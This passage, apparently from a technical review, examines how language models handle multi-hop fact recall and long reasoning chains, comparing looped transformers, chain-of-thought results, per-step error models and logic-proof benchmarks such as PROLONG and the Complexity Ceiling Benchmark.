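layers, where *p* is the number of bits per value, *d* the width of the network and *H* the number of attention heads. For the smallest GPT-2, with 768 units and 12 heads, at 16 bits this amounts to one layer for every 1.2 million hops. The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but it can't explain why any real network fails at four hops.

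**Reusing the same layers.** If the problem is that a fact is stored in layers the calculation has already passed, running the same layers again should solve it. Kohli and colleagues tested this with 40,000 facts, 5% of which appeared in no two-hop training question. When a question combined two of these unused facts, an ordinary eight-layer transformer could find the intermediate entity but never got the second hop right, because training had given it no reason to store those facts in its deeper layers. A four-layer network run twice, which takes the same amount of computation, first memorised the training questions, then handled new combinations of facts it had practised combining, and only much later learned to combine the unused ones.

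The looped networks also answered questions with more hops than those in training if they ran more times. But running them too many times made the answers worse, which also limits the method on very long chains.

In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of the same networks. The intermediate entities became readable in the order of the chain. When the researchers replaced the part of the state that represented one entity, the network continued the chain from the new entity and changed its final answer. When they substituted a state that had reached the same entity by another route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases.

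The two released networks needed two and four passes through the four-layer block to reach 80% accuracy on six-hop chains. On twelve-hop chains they needed five and six passes, or 20 to 24 layers, so each hop took about two layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and failed at two hops on invented facts, so the number of layers can't be the immediate limit for such a model. Where the facts are stored and the form in which the network retrieves them seem to matter more.

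Part of GPT-6 Astra also loops in this way, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026). This may be one reason Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol on the airport questions, but the two models probably differ in other ways, and the comparison can't separate the causes.

### The cost in training questions and in size

Longer chains also take far more training questions to learn. Using 500 people and 20 relations, Yao and colleagues counted how many training questions a network needed to answer at least 80% of new ones correctly. Every fact also appeared in the training data. For two hops, they used half of all possible questions without looking for the minimum.

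| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Needed if the network learns easier questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The number of training questions a network needs rises tenfold with each hop. The share of possible questions it needs falls from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, so the networks are learning more than a list of answers. Accuracy rises abruptly, from 6.3% for a network trained on one million four-hop questions to 100% with two million.

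The last column gives the number of questions at the longest length when training began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less. Yao and colleagues found that the early stages set up the first lookups in the lower layers, and the later stages built on them.

To find out why longer chains need more training questions, they limited the first two relations of the four-hop questions to a single option each. The original 20,000 questions were then enough. They conclude that the extra questions are needed because the number of combinations of relations multiplies by 20 with every hop, not because the chain contains more facts. The test doesn't fully separate these two explanations, because if the first two relations never change, the network can learn a direct link from each starting person to the person two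 steps along, which also shortens the chain.

Large language models learn from ordinary text, where people rarely answer four-hop questions without mentioning the steps in between. Given these figures, the models are unlikely to combine four facts from memory reliably.

A network that learns the task must also be large enough to store what it needs. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculate the required size for *N* entities, *R* relations and *k* hops when the facts follow no pattern. The embedding is the list of numbers that represents each entity when the network reads it, and the width is the number of units in the part of a layer that looks things up.

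| Way of answering | Layers | Embedding size | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written steps, facts stored in the layers | *k* | *k* + log *N* + log *R* | *N* × *R* |
| No written steps, answers stored in the embeddings | *k* | *Rᵏ* log *N* + *k* | *Rᵏ* log *N* |
| Written steps | 1 | *R* log *N* + *k* | *R* log *N* |

With a million entities, 20 relations and four hops, and ignoring constant factors, the first design needs a width of 20 million. It also needs a complete table of the facts in each of its four layers, because it does the lookups one after another. The second design stores the answer to every possible question about an entity in that entity's embedding, so each embedding needs 3.2 million numbers for four hops and 1.3 billion for six. With written steps, one layer with a width of about 400 is enough for any number of hops.

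Writing out the intermediate entities saves so much because the network reads each entity's name back and finds all 20 facts about that entity in the name's embedding. It never needs more than one entity's facts at a time.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that the two designs without written steps are close to the best possible at the extremes, though it leaves a gap for networks of intermediate size. The bound assumes that the network makes no mistakes, and real facts have patterns that let a network store them more compactly, so real models may need less than the bound implies.

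### What writing the steps changes

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested Qwen-2.5-32B with and without room for written reasoning on competition problems from MATH and school word problems from GSM8K. The model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning in one condition and only a short answer in the other, with a limit of 64 tokens for MATH and 32 for GSM8K. The number of steps is a rough count of equations for MATH and of calculator operations for GSM8K.

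| Accuracy (%) | 1 step | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, answer only | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, written steps | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, written steps | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |

Problems with more equations are usually harder in other ways, so the scores without written steps don't measure the effect of length alone. But a difficult topic should lower the score in both conditions. On MATH, the score falls by 30 points without written steps and by fewer than 6 with them, so most of the 30-point fall must come from having to do the work internally. The figures for the longest GSM8K problems are unreliable because there are only 14 such problems, and a score of 7.1% means one correct answer. Seven steps is also short compared with the proofs that researchers give to reasoning models.

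When Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K comparison with new names and numbers in the problems, the advantage of written steps grew from 54 to 60 points, so memorised answers don't explain the gap. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests in which most questions depend on recalling one fact, written steps added 0 to 4.6 points across three models.

(The study also reports scores for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the answer-only scores by number of steps average about 16%, while the overall score is given as 62%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

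Writing out the steps puts the intermediate results into the text and also adds computation, because the model runs its whole network again for every token. Kurtulush points out that the comparison can't separate these two effects.

Filler numbers before Gemini 3 Pro's answers raised its two-hop score from 46% to 60%. They add computation without adding any intermediate results, but they don't lengthen the chain of calculations, because a layer can read only what earlier layers produced, however many tokens there are. Claude Opus 4.5 was near chance on the four-hop questions in the same set when it had to answer at once, but got more than 95% of them right when it could write out its reasoning.

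## Whether accuracy falls by a constant factor per step

By writing out its steps, a language model can follow chains of dozens of links, which is long enough to test whether accuracy over *n* steps follows the formula *pⁿ*. If the formula holds, the per-step accuracy *p* for a given model and task predicts the score at any length. Chapra and colleagues built the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark to measure *p*. It has three tasks with lengths from 5 to 50 steps in increments of 5, and the model must write down the whole state after every step before it gives its final answer.

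### Grids, variables and alliances

One step of each task looks like this:

- A 3 by 3 grid starts with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. The instruction to rotate it clockwise gives 7 4 1, 8 5 2 and 9 6 3. Other steps shift the middle row or swap corners.
- Seven variables, A to G, hold seven different digits. If B is 4 and C is 9, "set A to B plus C mod 10" makes A equal to 3, the last digit of 13.
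- Ten agents form alliances and rivalries. If agents 1 and 2 are allies, and so are 3 and 4, a new alliance between 2 and 3 also makes allies of 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4.

Five models each tried 40 problems per task at each of the ten lengths, for a total of 6,000 trials. The models date from early 2025 or before, and none is a reasoning model, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems but still useful for testing the formula.

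For each model and task, Chapra and colleagues choose the value of *p* that makes the ten observed scores most likely. Success then falls to 50% at a length of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on alliances, *p* is 0.863, so the length is −0.693 / −0.147, or about 4.7 steps. The table gives each fitted *p*, with the 50% length in brackets.

| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
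| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 (9.4) | 0.987 (53) | 0.863 (4.7) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 (9.6) | 0.950 (13.5) | 0.736 (2.3) |
| DeepSeek | 0.924 (8.8) | 0.955 (15.1) | 0.684 (1.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 (1.5) | 0.767 (2.6) | no usable fit |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.688 (1.9) | 0.634 (1.5) | no usable fit |

Half-success lengths are very sensitive to *p* when it is close to one. The 95% interval for Claude on variables is 0.985 to 0.989, which corresponds to half-success lengths of 46 to 63 steps.

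The shortest problems had five steps, so results for shorter lengths are extrapolations. Claude solved only 35% of the five-step problems on alliances, so its accuracy crossed one half below five steps. Chapra and colleagues say that 4.7 steps matches this crossing, but the five-step score alone gives a *p* of 0.81 and a half-success length of 3.3 steps.

### Testing the fit

These are Claude's predicted and observed accuracies (%):

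| Steps | Variables, predicted | Observed | Grid, predicted | Observed | Alliances, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94 | 97.5 | 69 | 57.5 | 48 | 35 |
| 10 | 88 | 90 | 48 | 25 | 23 | 5 |
| 20 | 77 | 67.5 | 23 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 68 | 57.5 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 52 | 55 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 5 |

The formula does well on variables, and with only 40 problems per length, the differences between its predictions and the results could easily be due to chance. Its predictions on the grid are too high for short problems and too low for long ones. Chance is not a good explanation for these errors, because a model with a true success rate of 48% would solve ten or fewer of 40 problems less than 1% of the time.

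A constant factor *p* per step fits poorly because accuracy drops quickly and then levels off. Claude's five-step grid score implies a *p* of about 0.895, which would give 0.4% accuracy at 50 steps. But Claude solved 4 of 40 problems (10%) at that length, so the fitted *p* rises to 0.929, which is too high for the short problems.

Chapra and colleagues state that the formula fits "without exception" and explains more than 90% of the variance in accuracy on the grid and on variables. But by their own figures, it explains about 92% of the variance on the grid for Gemini and only about 25% for Claude. They draw fitted curves for Gemini on the grid and Claude on variables, two of the better cases.

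The formula fits DeepSeek's results on variables even worse. It predicts 79% accuracy on five-step problems and 40% on twenty-step ones, but DeepSeek solved 37.5% and 52.5%. Many of DeepSeek's failures on short problems must come from something other than the number of steps. For example, it may have misread one of the instructions, which would affect short and long problems alike.

Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct final answers followed a wrong intermediate step, which pushes the observed scores above what the formula predicts. On the grid, such answers made up 21% of Claude's correct answers, about 15 of 73. Claude got ten grid problems right at 45 and 50 steps combined, and answers of this kind could account for all ten, although Chapra and colleagues don't break them down by length. Gemini had almost none on the grid, and its score fell to zero at 50 steps.

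Correct answers that follow a wrong intermediate step have been called lucky guesses, but some could have another explanation. If the value of A is wrong and the next step replaces it with a value computed from B and C, the error disappears.

In alliance problems, one error causes others. If a model fails to write down that agents 1 and 4 are allies, it has no reason in its notes to connect 1 with 5 when 4 later allies with 5, and each new member of the group adds another wrong pair. On the grid, a rotation only moves a wrong number to another cell. In failed alliance problems, the first wrong step came after about three or four steps on average for all five models, whereas Claude reached about step 18 on variable problems.

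Chapra and colleagues say that a model can't recover from such an error, and suggest that the limit lies in the architecture of transformers. This seems too strong, because the list of updates is still in the prompt and a model could start again from there. On 20 problems with 15 steps, Claude solved none with the ordinary prompt and none when told to restate every relationship after each step, but it solved four when the prompt gave each agent a labelled position. At least part of the difficulty is therefore in keeping orderly notes.

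### Chains of equalities

If all the updates are alliances, the alliance task is to work out which agents belong to the same group. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this problem on its own in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*. A program takes up to 144 variables and links each pair with a fixed probability. The prompt lists the links as equalities, such as a1 = a2 and a2 = a3, and asks whether two variables are equal. Depth is the number of links on the shortest path between the two variables.

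With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V3.2 made errors on 4.4% of questions at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would be wrong only half the time, although Zheng and colleagues describe the 85% figure as close to random. Two variables with a route between them are always equal, so the model answered "no" to 85% of the depth-3 questions. It seems to have answered "no" whenever it didn't find a direct link. Accuracy at each depth therefore depends partly on how readily a model answers "yes".

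DeepSeek-R1-250528, a reasoning model, had an error rate of about 0.04% at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. Zheng and colleagues attribute the increase to errors multiplying along the chain. But if per-step accuracy were constant, such a small error rate would grow only in proportion to depth, from 0.04% to about 0.09%. The measured rate roughly doubled with each extra hop, so the constant-factor formula underestimates the errors here, whereas it overestimates them on Claude's long grid problems.

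Network density changes along with depth, however. Distant pairs are most common in sparse networks, which often have few other routes between two variables, so missing a single link does more harm. R1 made the most errors at about one link per variable (roughly 72 equalities), where routes are also longest. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning did worst at about five links per variable (some 360 equalities).

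At 144 variables, R1's worst error rate over all link probabilities was about 3.4%, compared with about 1.0% for GPT-5 mini and for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning. Adding definitions of equality or worked examples to the prompt hardly helped the non-reasoning version, but describing the problem as a graph helped more.

### When the same step gets harder

The formula assumes that a step is equally difficult in a short task and in a long one. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model multiplies its current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. A 24-step problem is identical to the first half of a 48-step one.

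Zhao gave 100 such problems to Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, and ran each one eight times. Among runs that were correct through step 18, the model made an error in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when those steps ended the task, and in 13.4% when they were in the middle of a 48-step task.

In a second experiment, doubling the task lowered the share of runs with the first 24 steps right by 9.5 percentage points, mainly because the lists in the prompt were longer. The longer lists lowered it by 11.5 points and the request for more steps by 1.3, while a small change in wording raised it by 3.3. The longer lists added only 144 tokens, far less than the context lengths at which models usually start to do worse. Finding the 20th entry seems to be harder in a list of 48 than in a list of 24, but longer lists also made the model write more, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

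Zhao repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b with 48 and 96 steps and found that accuracy on the shared steps fell by 31.5 points. The longer lists accounted for about half of that loss. Restarting Qwen3-8B from the correct value at step 24 reduced its errors on the second half to the level of a short task.

This makes a fitted *p* hard to interpret. If every step gets harder as the whole task gets longer, scores fall faster than any single *p* would predict, but researchers can't tell from final scores alone whether late steps are harder or every step is harder in longer tasks. Zhao proves that as long as each problem's chance of success falls with length, a model in which early steps are equally hard at every length can reproduce the final scores exactly. Only scores at a fixed checkpoint inside the task can distinguish the two explanations.

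Sinha and colleagues found that a model's own earlier errors can also raise its error rate. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked for a running total, with one new word per turn and no written reasoning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below half within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. With a faultless history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Models made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose.

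Qwen3 models with reasoning did not have this problem, and their written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. In a single turn with reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 additions. But a sum is easier than a chain, because its parts don't depend on each other.

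In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays level at first instead of falling by a constant factor per step. In their account, a transformer attends slightly to the wrong tokens at every point, and the resulting noise grows with the length of the text. The output stays correct until the noise crosses a threshold, much as a slightly wrong measurement still rounds to the right whole number.

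Their formula has two parameters, one for the noise rate *r* and one for the number of directions *q* in which the output can go wrong. When *q* is 2, accuracy at length *c* is

1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

The table compares this with a constant factor when both give 50% at length 50.

| Length | Constant factor | Noise and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 100% |
| 25 | 71% | 94% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
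| 100 | 25% | 16% |

Tests of the formula used about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks included reversing a list, multiplication, and the multiply-and-add chains that Zhao later used. The formula fitted well in nearly all cases. The clear exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The model may have switched methods as the numbers got longer, since the formula fitted again when the prompt required a single method.

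A curve with two parameters should fit better than a curve with one, so the good fits alone don't establish that noise in attention is the cause. A prompt that labelled each digit with its place improved multiplication, which gives the noise explanation some independent support. The two-parameter formula can't replace *pⁿ* everywhere, because Claude's scores on the 3 by 3 grid have no plateau.

### Errors that cluster and errors that models repair

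Some researchers argue that long outputs are more reliable than *pⁿ* suggests because most steps carry almost no risk of error. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) separate a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If each key token had a 1% chance of error and the others had none, a 10,000-token text with 900 key tokens would be error-free about 0.01% of the time. With 100 key tokens the figure would be 37%, and with 20 it would be 82%.

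The argument therefore holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If key tokens stayed at 9% of the text, accuracy would still decay exponentially, but at a lower rate. Arbuzov and colleagues offer slower growth as a hypothesis and haven't fitted their curve to any benchmark. The argument also gives little reason to expect accuracy to hold up on multi-hop questions, where every extra hop adds something the model has to get right.

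There is better evidence that failures cluster in particular problems. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are language models that use software tools, on chains of up to 20 subtasks with web services. If each subtask failed independently at the rate measured on its own, 41% of the 20-subtask chains would succeed. The 19 models actually succeeded on 74%. Part of the gap comes from grading, because a long chain is not checked at every intermediate step. The rest is consistent with some chains being hard throughout and others easy. In 169 of the 219 failed runs the agent did everything right except deliver the final answer, and 167 of those came from just two of the nine simulated environments behind these figures. (The figures leave out two more environments, in which no model completed a 20-subtask chain.)

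*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) finds that errors cluster by type. On a 50-hop task, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name, while other kinds of error hardly grew with length. This is similar to Zhao's result with lists. Models seem to remain able to do each operation but become worse at finding what to apply it to.

Ord proposed in 2025 that AI agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. He withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton's analysis found that a falling rate fitted every model better. With Hamilton's typical estimate, an agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would succeed on about 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% at a constant rate. It would do worse on short tasks, succeeding on 74% of fifteen-minute tasks instead of 84%.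 Claude's grid scores follow the same pattern.

Zhao objects that a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, would produce the same curve. But measurements within individual tasks point to a rising failure rate. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a first error.

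*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also reports that success falls faster than a constant factor predicts, but its average success rate fell more slowly. Its ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on tasks about four times as long, where a constant factor predicts about 34%. One model, Qwen3 30B, did fall faster than predicted, to 22% rather than 33%.

Models can sometimes recover from a mistake in their own written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning for school maths problems. Models from the R1 family still gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases, without correcting the error in the text. Qwen3-4B went back in its text and recovered in 43% of cases on those problems and 82% on harder competition problems. Some of the right answers after wrong steps in the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark may also come from repairs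 that don't appear in the text.

Models without special reasoning training can also recover from errors in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some recovery in every model tested, although planted errors meaningfully reduced the accuracy of all except R1.

Models seem to have more trouble repairing their own errors than planted ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a reasoning model's first step was wrong, its final answer was usually wrong. The difference probably arises because a planted error can land on a step the model would normally get right, whereas its own errors occur where it is already weak. Recovery rates for planted errors therefore probably overstate how often a model repairs its own errors in a long chain.

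## Long proofs stated in the prompt

Scores on long proofs are hard to interpret without knowing how many steps each proof takes, and branching makes that number hard to see. Two tests from late 2026 put every rule and fact in the prompt but give seemingly conflicting results on how long a proof language models can follow. In PROLONG, the Prolog test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, most of the eight reasoning models score close to the 50% chance level beyond proof depth 10. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) report that most of sixteen small open models stay at or near 100% on chains of 128 links. Counting the steps and checking which answers are correct resolves much of this conflict.

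### What a proof of depth 22 contains

Al-Negheimish and colleagues give an everyday version of one of their problems. It has four rules:

- An employee may use a system if they have approval for it and have finished security training.
- An employee has approval if the system is on the authorised list and the employee has verified status.
- An employee has verified status if they have passed a background check.
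- An employee passes the background check if the company has confirmed their identity.

The facts are that the payroll system and the HR portal are on the authorised list, that Alice has finished her training, and that the company has confirmed her identity. May Alice use the HR portal? Prolog works backwards from the question:

1. Alice needs approval and training. Her training is a fact.
2. For approval, the portal must be on the list, which is a fact, and Alice needs verified status.
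3. For verified status, she must have passed the background check.
4. For the background check, the company must have confirmed her identity, which is a fact.

The longest branch uses four rules, so the proof depth is four, but the whole proof has to establish seven statements. The test replaces the words with letters such as p and q. The two names in a statement can also swap places from one rule to the next, so a model has to track their order.

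Most programs of this depth are larger than the example, because a rule typically has two conditions. These are the medians:

| Proof depth | Rules | Facts | Statements in the proof | Prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 133 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 229 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

A proof of depth 22 has about 255 statements per level. An ordinary Prolog interpreter checks the whole proof in under half a second.

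Each of the twelve depths has 100 programs, and each program has one provable and one unprovable question, for 2,400 questions in total. For the unprovable question, the program includes a second copy of the facts with different names and one fact altered. If the second employee were Bob, for example, the program might list his training but confirm Carol's identity instead of his. About half the facts in a prompt are therefore irrelevant to the question, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues say that a proof needs every rule and fact.

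All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow proofs. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with it through depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at 22. (The abstract of an earlier version, by Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, makes the stronger claim that all models fall to chance. GPT-5.5's 67% comes from 200 questions, so it is too far above 50% to be luck.)

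The per-step accuracy implied by GPT-5.5's score of 67% at depth 20 depends on what counts as a step. If the model guesses whenever it loses track of the proof, it completes about 34% of the proofs. With 20 steps per proof, that would mean an accuracy of 0.947 per step. The median proof at that depth has 4,255 statements, though, which would mean an accuracy of 0.99975 per statement, so a model can be extremely reliable on each statement and still fail most of these proofs.

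### Plain chains whose answer is always True

Islam and colleagues' chains don't branch. A chain of three links looks like this, with letters in place of the random strings in the real prompts:

- If A then B.
- If B then C.
- If C then D.
- A holds. Is D true?

A model has to choose between True, False and Indeterminate. For example, if A gives B, B gives C and C gives D, the answer is True. Chain lengths run from 1 to 128, doubling at each step.

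At 128 links, eleven of the sixteen models made no mistakes, including all seven instruction-tuned models, which normally answer directly. The other five are all reasoning models. Three scored 95%, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 85%, and a version of Llama 8B trained on R1's outputs scored 70%.

A chain of 128 links has 129 statements to establish, about as many as a PROLONG proof of depth 8, which has 119. Four open models that Al-Negheimish and colleagues studied more closely averaged 84% at depth 8. Most of PROLONG's decline therefore occurs on proofs with more statements than the longest plain chain, and the two sets of results conflict much less than the figures 128 and 10 suggest.

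The plain chains are also easier to pass without reasoning, because a model that always answered True would score 100% at every length. The instruction-tuned models could output only 128 tokens, about one per link in the longest chains, so they can't have written those chains out. Detkov and colleagues' much larger models scored below 30% on six-hop chains without written steps, which makes perfect scores on 128 links suspicious.

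In principle, a network could merge neighbouring links, as Mohsenvand's layer joins family relations, so that "if A then B" and "if B then C" become "if A then C". Seven rounds of merging would reduce 128 links to one. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) shows that with this merging rule a chain of five links has 42 minimal proofs, and that no step appears in all of them. Every proof still uses all five links, but a system does not have to follow one fixed sequence of five steps.

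Another part of Islam and colleagues' benchmark suggests a simpler explanation for the perfect scores, which is that the models may habitually answer True. In these prompts, a premise denies one of the intermediate statements in a five-link chain, and the correct answer is Indeterminate. In 840 attempts, the seven instruction-tuned models gave that answer once and mostly said True. The prompt never tells a model to use Indeterminate for conflicting premises, so the failures don't prove that the models missed the conflict. But a habit of answering True would produce both the 100% scores where True is correct and the scores of almost 0% where it isn't.

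The habit can't be absolute, because accuracy fell when Islam and colleagues surrounded a four-link chain with irrelevant rules. Llama 3.1 8B dropped to 90% with 32 such rules, and Phi-4-mini dropped to 80% with 128. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs balanced answers to separate reasoning from a preference for one label.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested eight models on programs of 4 to 128 if-then rules, allowing little or no written reasoning. In half the programs the rules prove the goal, and in the other half the proof breaks at one point. With four rules, the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered correctly on both of two wordings 95.5% of the time. With 32 rules, all eight models were within four points of chance (50%) on the original wording. The test is harder than a plain chain because rules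 can have two conditions and the programs contain irrelevant rules. Even so, the results make it unlikely that smaller models were following 128 links without writing anything down.

### Rule order and twenty trials

Islam and colleagues list the rules of a plain chain from first to last and don't mention shuffling them. A model can follow the rules in order, and the last rule ends with the statement in the question. PROLONG shuffles its rules and facts, so a model has to search for the next one at each step.

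It is unclear how much shuffling the premises lowers accuracy on chains this long. According to *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), earlier experiments found that reordering the premises can change a model's accuracy without changing the logic. Jiang and Zhai found that reshuffling changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points, but their original lists were already in random order, so the result doesn't show how much chain order would help.

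Their main test shows that a long chain isn't necessarily hard, even with shuffled input and balanced answers. The prompt describes a queue of 4 to 1,024 people through comparisons of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks about the people at the two ends. Across all these lengths, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% without reasoning, 97.7% at its low reasoning setting and 99.9% at its high one.

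However, the question about the two ends allows a shortcut. Suppose the comparisons are:

- Ben is in front of Cara.
- Ann is in front of Ben.
- Cara is in front of Dev.

A prompt might compare people's positions in a queue and ask whether Ann is in front of Dev. If Ann appears in only one comparison, in front of someone, she must be first in the queue, so the answer is yes whatever the other comparisons are. Jiang and Zhai point out this shortcut and don't treat the length of the queue as a number of reasoning steps. At 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 on its high setting scored 94% with the original wording but 65% when about half the comparisons were worded in reverse, as in "Bob is behind Amy", although this change would not affect a purely logical procedure.

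The plain-chain scores are also imprecise, because each model had only 20 trials per length. Even 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%. At 128 links, two models had fewer trials because Islam and colleagues excluded those that ran out of room. This left 18 trials for gpt-oss-20b and only three of 20 for the smaller setup of Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The latter scored 100% on its three trials, but its true accuracy could be as low as 44%. PROLONG instead counts a missing answer as a failure.

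### Separating depth from text length

In PROLONG, deeper proofs have longer prompts (the correlation is 0.97), so a model might fail because the proof is deep or because the text is long. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues first fitted a statistical model to the four open models' scores, nearly all the decline appeared to come from text length, but that split isn't reliable because depth and length are so closely correlated.

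They therefore asked questions of different depths about the same program. In the access rules, for example, whether Alice may use the portal is a depth-4 question, whether she has approval is depth 3, whether she has verified status is depth 2, and whether she has passed the background check is depth 1. The prompt barely changes, so its length can't explain a difference in accuracy.

The experiment used 50 programs of depth 10, with a provable and an unprovable question at each of six depths. The table gives the average accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-4B.

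| Proof depth | Original test | Prompt length (tokens) | Same program for all depths (2,604 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 133 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 197 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 351 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 690 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 1,329 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2,543 | 0.68 |

Text length and question depth both affect accuracy. A question of depth 0 only requires the model to check whether one fact is in the list, and the longer text alone lowers accuracy on it by 14 points. With the text fixed, accuracy falls another 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10. At depth 10, the two versions agree to within 1.5 points, as expected, because their prompts are about equally long.

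The experiment doesn't separate depth from the total number of steps. A question of depth 8 still requires far more statements than one of depth 2, about 119 versus 7 in the original programs. A proof with one long branch and few side branches might be much easier than a proof of the same depth with many. The experiment also stops at depth 10 and leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it is unknown how much of their later decline comes from the length of the text.

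Juran and colleagues control the number of steps more directly. They noticed that test makers usually build a proof of the desired depth and then assume the problem needs all of it. In FLD×2, a widely used collection of logic problems, a problem with a stated depth of 5 has only about two steps that every proof must contain. Their own generator rejects a problem if any proof can avoid one of the planned steps. (PROLONG avoids most such shortcuts because each kind of statement has only one rule that can prove it.)

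For each of their problems, a model decides whether a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them, or is neutral, meaning that the premises don't settle it. These are the accuracies (%) on problems where the statement follows or contradicts:

| Steps that every proof needs | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low reasoning effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
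| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 89 | 40 | 13 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |

Text length can't explain gpt-oss-120b's decline, because even among problems with fewer than 15 premises, its accuracy fell from 58% with up to seven steps to 17% with 13 or more. More reasoning effort hardly helped. The smaller gpt-oss-20b answered all 18 of its valid 128-link chains correctly, so the type of test can matter far more than the nominal number of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's perfect scores show that the problems are solvable as written and that some models can reliably solve problems requiring twenty steps.

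### Answering "unprovable" when the proof gets long

As PROLONG's proofs get deeper, models increasingly answer that the statement is unprovable. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 develop this bias beyond depth 10, and by depths 16 to 18 most of their answers are "unprovable". GPT-5.5 has a milder bias.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an extreme case. At depth 22 it wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements and correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so its accuracy was at most 47%. It would have scored 91% on a test with only unprovable statements and at most 3% on one with only provable statements. Scores on any test with the same correct answer for every question, like the plain chains, can be misleadingly high or low in the same way.

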